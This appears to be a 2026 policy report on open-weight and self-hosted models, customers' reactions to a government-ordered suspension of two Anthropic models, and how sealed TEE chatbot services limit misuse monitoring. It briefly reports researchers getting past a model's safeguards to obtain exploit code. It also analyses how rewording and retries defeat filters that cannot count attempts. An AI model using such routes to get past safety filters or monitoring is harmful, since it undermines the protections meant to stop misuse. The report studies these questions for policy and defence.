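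Moonshot AI promoted K3 as a model that everyone could use. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) put the minimum price of entry at 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000), which a bank can afford but a household can't. Buyers who can't afford that can use K3 through a host. Several hosts, including Fireworks and Together AI, had it ready on the day Moonshot AI published the weights.

Renting from a host still provides some independence, because the customer can switch to another. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 during the year, and Demirer and colleagues counted more than 20 hosts for some models as early as 2025. But competition between hosts also keeps prices low, so customers who care only about price get this independence too. We therefore can't tell from usage figures how many customers wanted it.

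### What a home computer can run

Buying hardware is better evidence of motive than choosing an open model, because self-hosting seldom saves an ordinary user money. If a host charges 23 cents per million tokens, a $2,500 graphics card pays for itself only after almost 11 billion tokens, even with free electricity. That is about three million questions of the average length on OpenRouter. Someone who buys the card just to chat probably wants privacy or independence, or enjoys the hobby. People who already own a gaming computer can try a local model for almost nothing, so their choice is weaker evidence of motive.

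At 4 bits per parameter, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters, about one forty-fourth of K3, and fewer once some of that is needed as working memory. In May 2026 the technology site Intelligibberish (2026) rated Qwen 3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the best choice for home graphics cards and found DeepSeek V4 Flash too large for a single card. Most home users therefore cannot run V4 Flash, even though it is an open model that its developer sells as a small, fast version, and was among the five most used models on OpenRouter in June. Some desktop computers have more memory available to a model, but they cost more.

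The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. For open-weight models of any size, it puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months.

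A forecast by a specialist in local AI implies a longer delay. In mid-2026, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that in roughly 18 months one 32-gigabyte card would match GLM 5.2, then among the largest open models. If that is right, home computers are about a year and a half behind the best open models and nearly two years behind the best closed ones. GLM 5.2 was itself well behind the leading models on hard programming work. In Moonshot AI's comparison, it scored 46.2 on the software engineering test DeepSWE, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0.

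How much quality users give up by running their own model depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the best available, while people mostly use considerably weaker ones for role-play and translation. People can therefore run a private companion or translator at home with little loss, but someone who wants an agent to write software usually has to choose between a capable model on somebody else's server and a weaker one that nobody can take away.

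### What ordinary people give up for privacy

Few chatbot users are developers, and even fewer would consider buying a graphics card to run a chatbot. The best experiments on how much the general public will pay for privacy predate chatbots, and most are about shopping or contact details.

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses, and offered half of the students a pizza to share with those friends. The students offered pizza were much less likely to protect their friends by entering false addresses. The offer had about the same effect on students who had said they cared strongly about privacy as on the others.

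Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012), in *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy*, let people buy DVDs from two online shops, one of which required more sensitive details, including the buyer's income. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost everyone used it. When the prices were the same, about half of the buyers still chose it.

People pay something for privacy when they can easily see the difference. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, displayed a privacy rating beside each shop in a list of search results. Shoppers paid about 60 cents extra, on products costing around $15, to buy from a shop with a good rating. That premium of about 4% is far smaller than the extra cost of running a good model at home.

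People also value privacy much more when they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that nobody would track and offered to swap it for a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers received the $12 card first, and only about one in ten swapped it for the anonymous $10 card.

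Users of ordinary chatbots are in the position of the second group. The provider stores their conversations from the start, and they would have to pay, switch or change a setting to prevent it. Instagram's encryption was also optional, and few users turned it on. If a large chatbot provider made chats private by default, its users might value the protection and resent losing it, even though few had asked for it. Conversations about illness or debt are more sensitive than a list of purchases, so people may also pay more to protect them than these experiments suggest. None of the four tested what people would pay for a product that its maker could not withdraw.

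Assistants sold as private have attracted far fewer users than ordinary ones. Venice, which promises not to store conversations on its servers, reported more than 400,000 registered users in January 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Even if everyone registered with Venice used it weekly, it had fewer than one user for every 500 of ChatGPT's. These figures are nearly two years old, and Venice may have grown faster than ChatGPT since. Venice also advertises uncensored models, so some of its customers may have come for fewer refusals rather than privacy. All its customers still depend on the company to keep its servers running.

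## What do customers do when a model is switched off?

Few companies that depend on a hosted model ever have to manage without it, but some of Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their launch. Both models began to return within three weeks, so figures on use and spending can help show whether customers left, arranged a backup or waited.

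### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, to help them defend against hackers. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

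The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order on Friday 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's findings. The order required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that night. Its other models kept working.

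The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Providers check access by account, and an account typically shows an email address, a payment method and a rough location. None of these establishes nationality, and a business account may have hundreds of users. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could be sure of excluding every foreigner only by excluding everyone.

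The government's first exemption avoided this problem by naming organisations instead of nationalities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let certain trusted partners and their foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

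Mayer Brown calls the order's legal basis novel. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. If the department can now treat remote access as an export, it could use the same power against other hosted models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous, saying that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI. Nearly 80 security specialists also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a White House official told Politico the order was a last resort after officials had spent hours begging the company to work with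 them. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could still use other models to get what Amazon's technique had unlocked. The shutdown did, however, stop anyone from using the same technique to look for something worse.

Customers who had waited for Fable got back a more restrictive product. It has an extra classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

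### Governments wanted independence and access

Politicians outside the United States treated the shutdown as proof that Washington could disable technology they relied on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that nations could be "unplugged overnight", and the British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. *Dependence Day?* (2026), which the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, proposed measures for greater European autonomy. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) reported in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* that the shutdown had revived the same debate in India.

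But governments also wanted the models back. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France argued for wider European access to models like Mythos. In doing so, he suggested that Europeans would not buy American AI if they feared Washington might "flip the switch", according to the law firm Cravath (2026).

Much of the policy that politicians cited was already under way. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, earlier in June. Canada published its national AI strategy shortly before the order, promising Canadians "choices in the AI tools they use". The shutdown gave both governments a vivid example but caused neither plan. It may have had more influence on a plan by advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely next British prime minister. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is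 back*, mentions that they were working on a strategy to reduce dependence on large American technology companies.

None of this shows that public bodies changed what they bought. Governments usually take months to award a contract, so figures from the summer would miss most of any effect. One deal known by the end of June went in Anthropic's favour, although it may have predated the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* mentions a 50% discount on Claude for California's state agencies and local governments.

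Companies can change faster. Kahn argued that the order had forced them to recognise that they needed at least a fall-back, and that many more American businesses were now talking about open models. But he added that the best open models came from China, and that Washington might stop American companies from using those too. A company could keep running a downloaded copy after such a ban, but that might be illegal.

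### Customers bought cheap models before, during and after

The software company Vercel publishes monthly figures from its gateway, through which businesses send requests to many different models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July, the first month after the suspension. The payments company Ramp tracks which American businesses pay for AI, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* also covers July. The June figures in the table include about eleven days before the order.

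| Measure | Before | June 2026 | July 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 11% (April) | 29% | 36% | Vercel |
| Open-weight share of spending | Under 4% (April) | Under 4% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Anthropic's share of spending | 65% (May) | 61% | 65% | Vercel |
| US businesses paying Anthropic | 41.0% (May) | 42.4% | 43.5% | Ramp |
| AI-buying businesses that use platforms serving many models | 4.5% (January) | 5.8% | 6.1% | Ramp |

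Open-weight use more than tripled between April and July, but most of the increase up to June came before the order. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) shows DeepSeek's share of tokens rising from under 1% in April to 17% in May, after it released its V4 models. The smaller one, V4 Flash, cost between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much as comparable Anthropic models, so customers had a reason to switch even if they hadn't lost access to anything.

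The timing of two more open-weight models makes the effect of the shutdown hard to isolate. Z.ai released GLM 5.2, built for long programming tasks, on 16 June at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Vercel attributes all of July's rise in open-weight spending to the two companies' latest models.

Daily figures help to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the new models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked the tokens that OpenRouter's users sent to each model. In early June, Z.ai's older model, GLM 5.1, received about 63 billion a day. On the three days after the shutdown it received 42, 36 and 50 billion. Two of those days fell on a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic to Z.ai's models did not jump until 16 June, when the company announced GLM 5.2, and it later settled at about 330 billion a day. Developers who had just lost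 Fable came when a better GLM model appeared, rather than rushing to the one they could already get.

The same analysis concludes that GLM took most of the market share that Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% at the end of June, but the launch week was unusually good for Anthropic, whose share had been 19.1% the week before. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew so much during the month that Anthropic was processing roughly a fifth more tokens at the end of June than in the week before the launch.

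Chinese models' share of American companies' use of OpenRouter rose sharply around the time of the shutdown. According to Quartz (2026), the share had exceeded 30% every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. By late July it was about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The shutdown may have encouraged some of these companies to try a Chinese model, but an OpenRouter analyst pointed to the models' prices, which were 60% to 90% lower than those of the leading American models.

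Vercel's open-weight shares include only models that four Chinese developers serve from their own machines. A business in those figures that switched from Claude to DeepSeek was therefore still under a developer's control, although it could now move the model to a different host.

### Anthropic lost a month's growth

Hammond (2026) reported in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. By July, annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. Analysts and investors told Hammond that customers now gave political uncertainty less weight than price and performance when choosing a model.

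Daily use of Fable on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level before the shutdown, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concludes that the work returned but the customers were different. However, the figure does not prove that the first customers left. Fable was available for only four days in June. If 100 teams tried it then and all of them returned in July, along with 900 new teams, nine in ten teams would be new even though none had left.

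Businesses elsewhere bought less of Fable than investors had hoped. It accounted for about 11% of spending on Anthropic's models in Ramp's July data, and Ramp blamed the price, roughly twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's chief economist also told Hammond that data-retention rules had put customers off, and attributed those rules to the Trump administration. But in its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the 30-day retention requirement as its own policy and admitted that it "carries real costs for us with customers". Some businesses may therefore have avoided Fable for privacy reasons rather than from fear of another shutdown.

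The June case was also a fairly mild test, because customers had used Fable for only a few days and the research firm Forrester judged that few had built it into their work. They could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. A long suspension of Opus would have interrupted far more work, and customers might have responded differently.

### Adding a supplier without leaving the first

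Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* suggests that businesses that took up open models mostly kept their existing providers. Among companies that paid for platforms serving many models, including open ones, 93.2% also paid Anthropic in June and 85.8% also paid OpenAI. Their median AI bill was $248 per employee, compared with about $11 across all businesses that bought AI. The platforms also sell access to closed models, so not all of these companies were using open ones.

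Many large customers had alternatives in place before the order. In May, most applications that handled over a million requests on Vercel's gateway used 11 or more models, while the smallest applications mostly used one. The large ones had good reason to use several models even if they never expected a shutdown, because a cheap model could handle the simple tasks. Switching models on the gateway requires changing one line of code, but a small business that had connected its software directly to Claude would have had more work to do.

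One set of card payments suggests the opposite, that companies were settling on a single provider. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, by the business card issuer Slash, examined software companies and startups that spent significantly on OpenAI or Anthropic. The share paying both fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July. Anthropic's share of all the AI spending that Slash identified rose from 48% to 68%. A company that paired Claude with an open model would still count as using one provider, so some may have had a backup that Slash's measure missed. But if the shutdown had frightened many startups into paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, the share doing so should have risen in July.

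Judging by these figures, the shutdown probably made a backup seem more prudent, but falling prices seem to have done more to get customers to use one. Few businesses left Anthropic, and open models remained a minority choice among American companies. By August, only 6.4% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* used platforms that serve many models.

### Three withdrawals with different reasons

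A backup is little use to someone who is attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and it left out free users who missed the model but could no longer select it. Other companies' chatbots could not give these users what they wanted, and no other company could host GPT-4o because OpenAI had never released the weights.

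Anthropic has also cut off customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 it barred companies more than 50% owned by businesses based in countries it does not serve, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. It argued that they could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic can enforce this rule without looking at what customers send the model, but it has to know who owns them. The barred companies had to leave or hide their ownership, and Z.ai quickly offered free tokens and help moving to its own models. When the US government withdrew Fable nine months later, Z.ai again had a replacement ready.

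The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a shutdown that had not happened. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions this designation as one reason some people suspected that the June order was targeting the company.

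When Anthropic challenged the designation in court, the government's lawyers argued that the company might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, during a military operation if it believed its limits were being crossed. Anthropic replied that it could not switch off the copies running on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon's fear did not depend on any past shutdown, and Anthropic's assurance was not enough to remove it. Yet the Pentagon quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI, which also develops closed models and sets conditions on their use, rather than insisting on a model it could own outright.

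### A backup and a private copy weaken different controls

The June order showed that remote shutdown works within hours. Anthropic obeyed the order even though it thought the order was wrong, which showed customers that a provider cannot promise to keep a model available. Each shutdown therefore gives even customers who trust the provider a reason to prepare for the next one.

How much that preparation weakens safety depends on what customers buy. Having a second hosted supplier makes revoking a customer's access and monitoring for misuse less effective, as splitting work between models does for misusers. But it does not let anyone keep using a model that its developer has withdrawn. If Fable had turned out to be dangerous, customers with a second supplier would have lost it along with everyone else.

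Backups could even make governments and providers more willing to shut down a dangerous model. If a hospital can move its work to another model within an hour, officials do not have to weigh a possible cyberattack against interrupted patient care. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, advises companies to plan for the loss of an AI model as they would for other business interruptions, and companies that do so have less reason to fight a shutdown.

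A private copy of an open-weight model also cannot be shut down remotely. The figures from the summer of 2026 show few signs that American businesses adopted private copies, although the gateways' data would not include them. European governments have a stronger reason to keep their own copies, since a second American supplier would not protect them from an order that applied to both suppliers. Their backup has to come from a domestic company, a third country or weights they already hold.

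## Can an AI service that cannot read its users' chats still stop misuse?

A government that runs its own copy of a model gets privacy along with independence, because nobody else handles its prompts. People who only want privacy can use a hosted service instead. Several companies now run models on their own servers in a way meant to stop even their own staff from reading the chats. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, launched one such chatbot, Confer, in December 2025. These services can still refuse requests, limit use and close accounts, but they lose most of their ways to find out which accounts to close.

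### How a sealed service handles a prompt

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can answer. Confer decrypts prompts inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the server. As Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the operator owns and runs the server, but the chip's maker, such as AMD, builds the barrier that keeps the operator out. The processor encrypts the sealed part's memory with keys that the rest of the server never receives.

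A Confer user signs in with a passkey, a credential that the user's device stores and uses in place of a password. According to heise's *Confer*, the device derives encryption keys from the passkey and never shares them with the company.

Before sending a prompt, the device checks what software the server is running, a step called remote attestation. When the sealed part starts up, the processor computes a hash of the software in it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor signs the hash with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, which proves that the hash comes from genuine hardware. The device compares the signed hash with a published one and sends nothing if the two differ. Confer also publishes its source code, so experts can check that the server runs the code they have read.

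The device and the sealed processor then set up a temporary key that only they hold. The device encrypts the prompt with this key and sends it through the rest of the server, which cannot read it. The sealed processor decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and sends back an encrypted answer. Large models also need graphics processors, which must have their own sealed mode and an encrypted connection to the main processor.

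Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If an operator openly published a program that copied every chat to the police, attestation would still succeed, so somebody has to read the code and tell users what it does.

### Meta, Apple and Google

Meta is the largest company to offer a sealed chatbot. It announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, compared it to "running a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode" (quoted in ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately*). *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes how Meta also hides who is asking by sending each request through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly knows where the request came from but cannot read it, and Meta's servers receive the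 encrypted request without the user's identity.

At launch, Incognito Chat accepted only text and forgot each conversation when the user left it. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a sealed version that Meta has since worked on for its glasses, which stores past conversations under a key only the user's device can supply. Privacy is still not the default across Meta's products. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported in late September that Muse, Meta's personal agent, used people's interactions for training unless they opted out, and that its sealed mode was not yet available.

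Marlinspike has announced that he will integrate Confer's technology so that it "underpins Meta AI" (Muffett, *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*). Meta now has an encrypted AI chat, Incognito Chat, but it is unclear how much of it comes from Confer. It runs on Private Processing, which Meta announced in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), eight months before Confer opened. Christakis and Swire trace the design to Private Processing and to Apple, without mentioning Confer.

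Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI tasks that are too demanding to run on the device. Christakis and Swire consider its design essentially the same as Meta's. Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, uses Google's own AI chips, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI is also working on sealed processing. Anthropic sees it as a way to keep users' data private and to protect Claude's weights from theft.

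### The cost, and how far to trust the seal

Sealing a large model barely slows it down. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran models with and without the protection on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. With it, a model with 32 billion parameters handled 0.3% fewer queries per second, and one with 3 billion handled 22% fewer. The smaller model slowed more because it finishes its calculations quickly and so spends a larger share of its time on encrypted transfers between the chips. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

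The largest models need many graphics processors, a setup the experiment did not test. In *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, Meta admits that data travels unencrypted between H100 processors when a model uses several of them. Meta considers this hard to exploit and is evaluating newer chips that encrypt the connection.

Confer charges $35 a month for unlimited use and more advanced models, according to Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*. Muse's cheaper paid plan costs $20. If encryption adds as little computing overhead as Biderman and colleagues found, it probably explains little of the price difference. Confer is a small company, and it can't use its customers' chats to train models or sell advertising.

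Auditors have found serious flaws in such systems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes vulnerabilities that would have broken WhatsApp's privacy promise. Christakis and Swire count 28 problems in the audit, eight of them severe. One let the software controlling the server give the sealed part a false description of its hardware and then read the protected memory. Meta fixed all eight severe problems before launch.

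Outsiders have also questioned the public log that lets them check Meta's software. The security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026 and found that 30 had never moved past their initial state and 10 had not been set up. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* notes that this casts doubt on these outside checks but does not show that Meta could read any chats. dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that the whole approach is unreliable when the potential attacker is as powerful as Meta. Meta owns the servers, so it is well placed to try physical attacks on the chips.

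These weaknesses matter to users, but they don't restore the operator's safety controls, because a company could not realistically run its daily misuse monitoring by secretly breaking into its own servers.

### What the operator can still see

Encryption hides what a message says, but the operator can still see when each message arrives and roughly how long it is, unless the service disguises its traffic. Confer also has to count messages, because it limits free users to 20 a day, and it needs some way to take payment from subscribers.

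The relay and anonymous credentials reduce what Meta sees about each person. The credentials are tokens that prove a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one. The glasses fetch their tokens at random times so that Meta can't match a token to a request by timing. According to Christakis and Swire, the auditors at NCC Group pointed out that the anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not combining what they know.

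This anonymity may weaken safety controls as much as the encryption does. An operator that can't read chats could still notice an account that sends 5,000 similar-sized messages every night, but not if it can't tell which requests belong to the same account.

### Controls that work inside the seal

| Control | Can it work if the operator cannot read chats? | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Confer, Incognito Chat |
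| Automatic filter | Yes, inside the sealed processor | Reported for Incognito Chat |
| Limits per account | Yes | Confer's free plan |
| Bans | Yes, but with little evidence of misuse | Incognito Chat can stop answering a user |
| Investigation by staff | Only of chats that users report | Incognito Chat |
| Reports to police | Only from user reports, or if a filter passes chats to staff | None known; OpenAI's plan would allow it |

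Trained refusals still work when a provider cannot read chats, because they are part of the model. Confer runs open-weight models, so it inherits the refusals their developers chose. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* warned that Confer's free version may decline questions that would be censored in China, while paying customers can choose other models. An operator could also load a model altered to refuse nothing, and attestation would correctly confirm that this model was running.

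An automatic filter can read everything inside the sealed processor and replace a harmful answer with a refusal. Meta never sees the prompt, the filter's output or the refusal. According to the white paper, Meta also hides how much data passes between the main model and any classifier, because the amount could reveal the classifier's output.

Which filters Incognito Chat uses is less certain. Christakis and Swire name three safety tools, but their source is a Meta page about Llama 3, an older model. Barczentewicz notes in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that Meta's press briefing mentioned only that the model itself refuses requests or changes the subject. Meta does have filters it could use. Sheasha (2026) describes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* separate models that inspect requests and responses in the ordinary version of Muse.

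Sealed hardware can make a filter harder for the operator to remove. An ordinary host can promise to filter requests and secretly stop, but a sealed host that removed its filter would have to run software with a different hash. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explores this approach as a way to enforce rules on AI without exposing users' data.

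The operator can't easily tell how well a sealed filter works, though. Providers normally improve their filters by studying harmful requests that got through and harmless ones that were blocked. Without those examples, Meta must rely on its own tests and on users who report conversations. It can still update the model for everyone at once, but it may take longer to learn that an update is needed. Jungco reports in *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* that Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, supports private AI chats but told the BBC that users are trusting the AI not to lead them astray.

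### Limits and bans

A service can limit how much each account uses without reading its chats, and these limits work best against misuse that takes many requests. Confer's limit of 20 free messages a day would stop someone from running a hacking agent that makes hundreds of requests, but not the Russian propagandist who got seven posts from ChatGPT with one prompt. Anyone willing to spend $35 can remove the limit with Confer's paid plan. A service with anonymous credentials could also set limits by giving each account a fixed number of tokens a day.

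The operator can also ban users, but normally only on the basis of account data. Incognito Chat responds to persistent misuse inside the chat. According to Good Morning America, Cathcart told reporters that it will refuse and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely". Christakis and Swire describe the block as temporary. Because the sealed processor keeps no records and cannot identify the user, the block probably doesn't carry over to a new chat unless the app on the phone stores it.

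An operator that can't count a user's failed attempts needs a much better filter to get the same protection as one that can. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and a misuser needs only one answer. If the service bans an account the first time the filter blocks it, each account gives the misuser a 10% chance of success. If the misuser can instead start a new chat and reword the request 40 times, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98%. This figure is too high because it assumes that every rewording has the same independent chance, whereas a good filter will block some requests however they are worded. But the misuser still gains a large advantage from being able to retry.

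The operator could count each account's misuse attempts and ban repeat offenders if the sealed processor released a short verdict each time, such as "malware request blocked", along with the account's name. The open-source project *confidential safety* proposes releasing only these verdicts, never the text of the chat. Users would still lose some privacy, because a record that someone's messages about suicide triggered a filter five times is sensitive even without the messages.

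### Why investigations are hardest to keep

A filter can catch a request for malware by examining that request alone. An influence campaign can usually be detected only by comparing many requests, which Meta cannot do with Incognito Chat. The sealed processor deletes each chat, and the anonymous routing hides which chats came from the same account. Meta's white paper also states the principle that an attacker should not be able to target one user without attacking the whole system. This protects a propagandist from Meta's investigators as much as it protects a journalist from a hostile government.

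Storing the chats would solve only part of the problem. When a user of Meta's glasses searches past conversations, the device sends its key to the sealed processor, which decrypts the history and searches it. A filter could then check the history for suspicious patterns, but it could compare the histories of fifty accounts run by one propagandist only if all fifty devices supplied their keys. The propagandist could also delete a history and start again. The designs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced for business customers who store no prompts avoid this problem because the customer has its own reasons to cooperate with the search.

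Investigators also work out what to look for as they go, while a filter flags only what its designers anticipated. Designers would be very unlikely to write a filter for the talk of wages and hiring that suggested to OpenAI who really ran the Social Research Center. Outside tips become less useful too. All Eyes on Wagner sent its tip to Anthropic, but the operator of a sealed service would have had no chats to search.

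User reports can't make up for a provider's inability to read chats. If someone sends a threat through a messaging app, the recipient can report it, but a chatbot conversation has only one human in it. That user may report a wrong or disturbing answer, but someone who has just received working malware has no reason to report it.

### Should a filter report users or only block them?

A service that cannot normally read its users' chats could still alert the police if its filter passed dangerous ones to staff. OpenAI's planned exception for threats to life appears to work this way. According to a company statement that Barczentewicz quotes, the exception also covers plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats.

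Barczentewicz objects that such a filter breaks the promise of privacy for everyone, including people whose chats it never passes on. Once a chat reaches a reviewer, the company holds a readable copy, with the same risks as any other stored chat. Users also can't know in advance which chats will reach a reviewer, because the filter is a language model whose judgement can change with a user's phrasing or a software update. Someone worried about mixing two medicines may therefore decide not to ask. Determined misusers will learn to get round the filter.

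A filter that only blocks avoids these problems because nothing leaves the sealed processor. If it makes a mistake, the user loses an answer but nobody reads the chat. But the mistake may be hard to correct because staff can't see what the filter blocked. In the summary of the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges.

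Barczentewicz is right that blocking keeps the privacy promise and reporting weakens it, but blocking alone does not address dangers outside the chat. If someone describes a plan to kill a relative, the model can refuse to help, but nobody will warn the relative. Most of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC come from uploaded files that match known abuse images. Incognito Chat launched without image uploads, so it would never have received those files. A sealed service that did accept images could block a match, but the police would lose a lead on whoever uploaded it.

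Providers also have a legal reason to prefer blocking. After killings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. Christakis and Swire mention the controversy over OpenAI's failure to alert the police. Lawsuits like these depend on what the provider knew or should have known, so a company that monitors its users more closely creates more evidence against itself. A company that can't read the chats has much less to disclose. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed the filter better, and Christakis and Swire expect accountability to shift towards those design decisions.

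Some critics of sealed processors want people to avoid the server. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device, and dkg calls local computing the baseline for privacy. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's newsletter recommends both Confer and programs for running models offline. People who run models on their own devices no longer have to trust Meta or AMD with their chats, but they are also no longer subject to the filters, limits and bans that a sealed service can still apply.

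## What happened to safety features when messaging was encrypted?

Sealed AI services are too new for anyone to know how much misuse their operators miss, but messaging apps have a longer record. Several use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it, not the company carrying it. WhatsApp has encrypted chats by default since 2016. Its owner, Meta, began encrypting Facebook Messenger chats by default in December 2023 and finished in summer 2024. Until then Meta had searched Messenger for child sexual abuse images, so reports from before and after the change give some idea of what the searches had caught.

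### Seven million fewer incidents

American law requires online companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, which also receives OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. The law doesn't require companies to look for it. Those that do look often compare a hash of each image with the hashes of known abuse images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 78 companies with access to its list of more than 12.1 million hashes. Hash matching misses new images, so some companies also use classifiers that try to recognise them. Neither method works on the servers of an encrypted service, which receive only scrambled data.

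NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, but more than half of that fall came from a change in counting. In 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle their reports about a single viral event, such as a widely shared meme, and Meta started doing so in March. Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, told Congress on NCMEC's behalf that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents, so the real fall was 7 million, or 19%.

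| Year | Reports received | Incidents, counting every one in a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 29.2 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | Not given |

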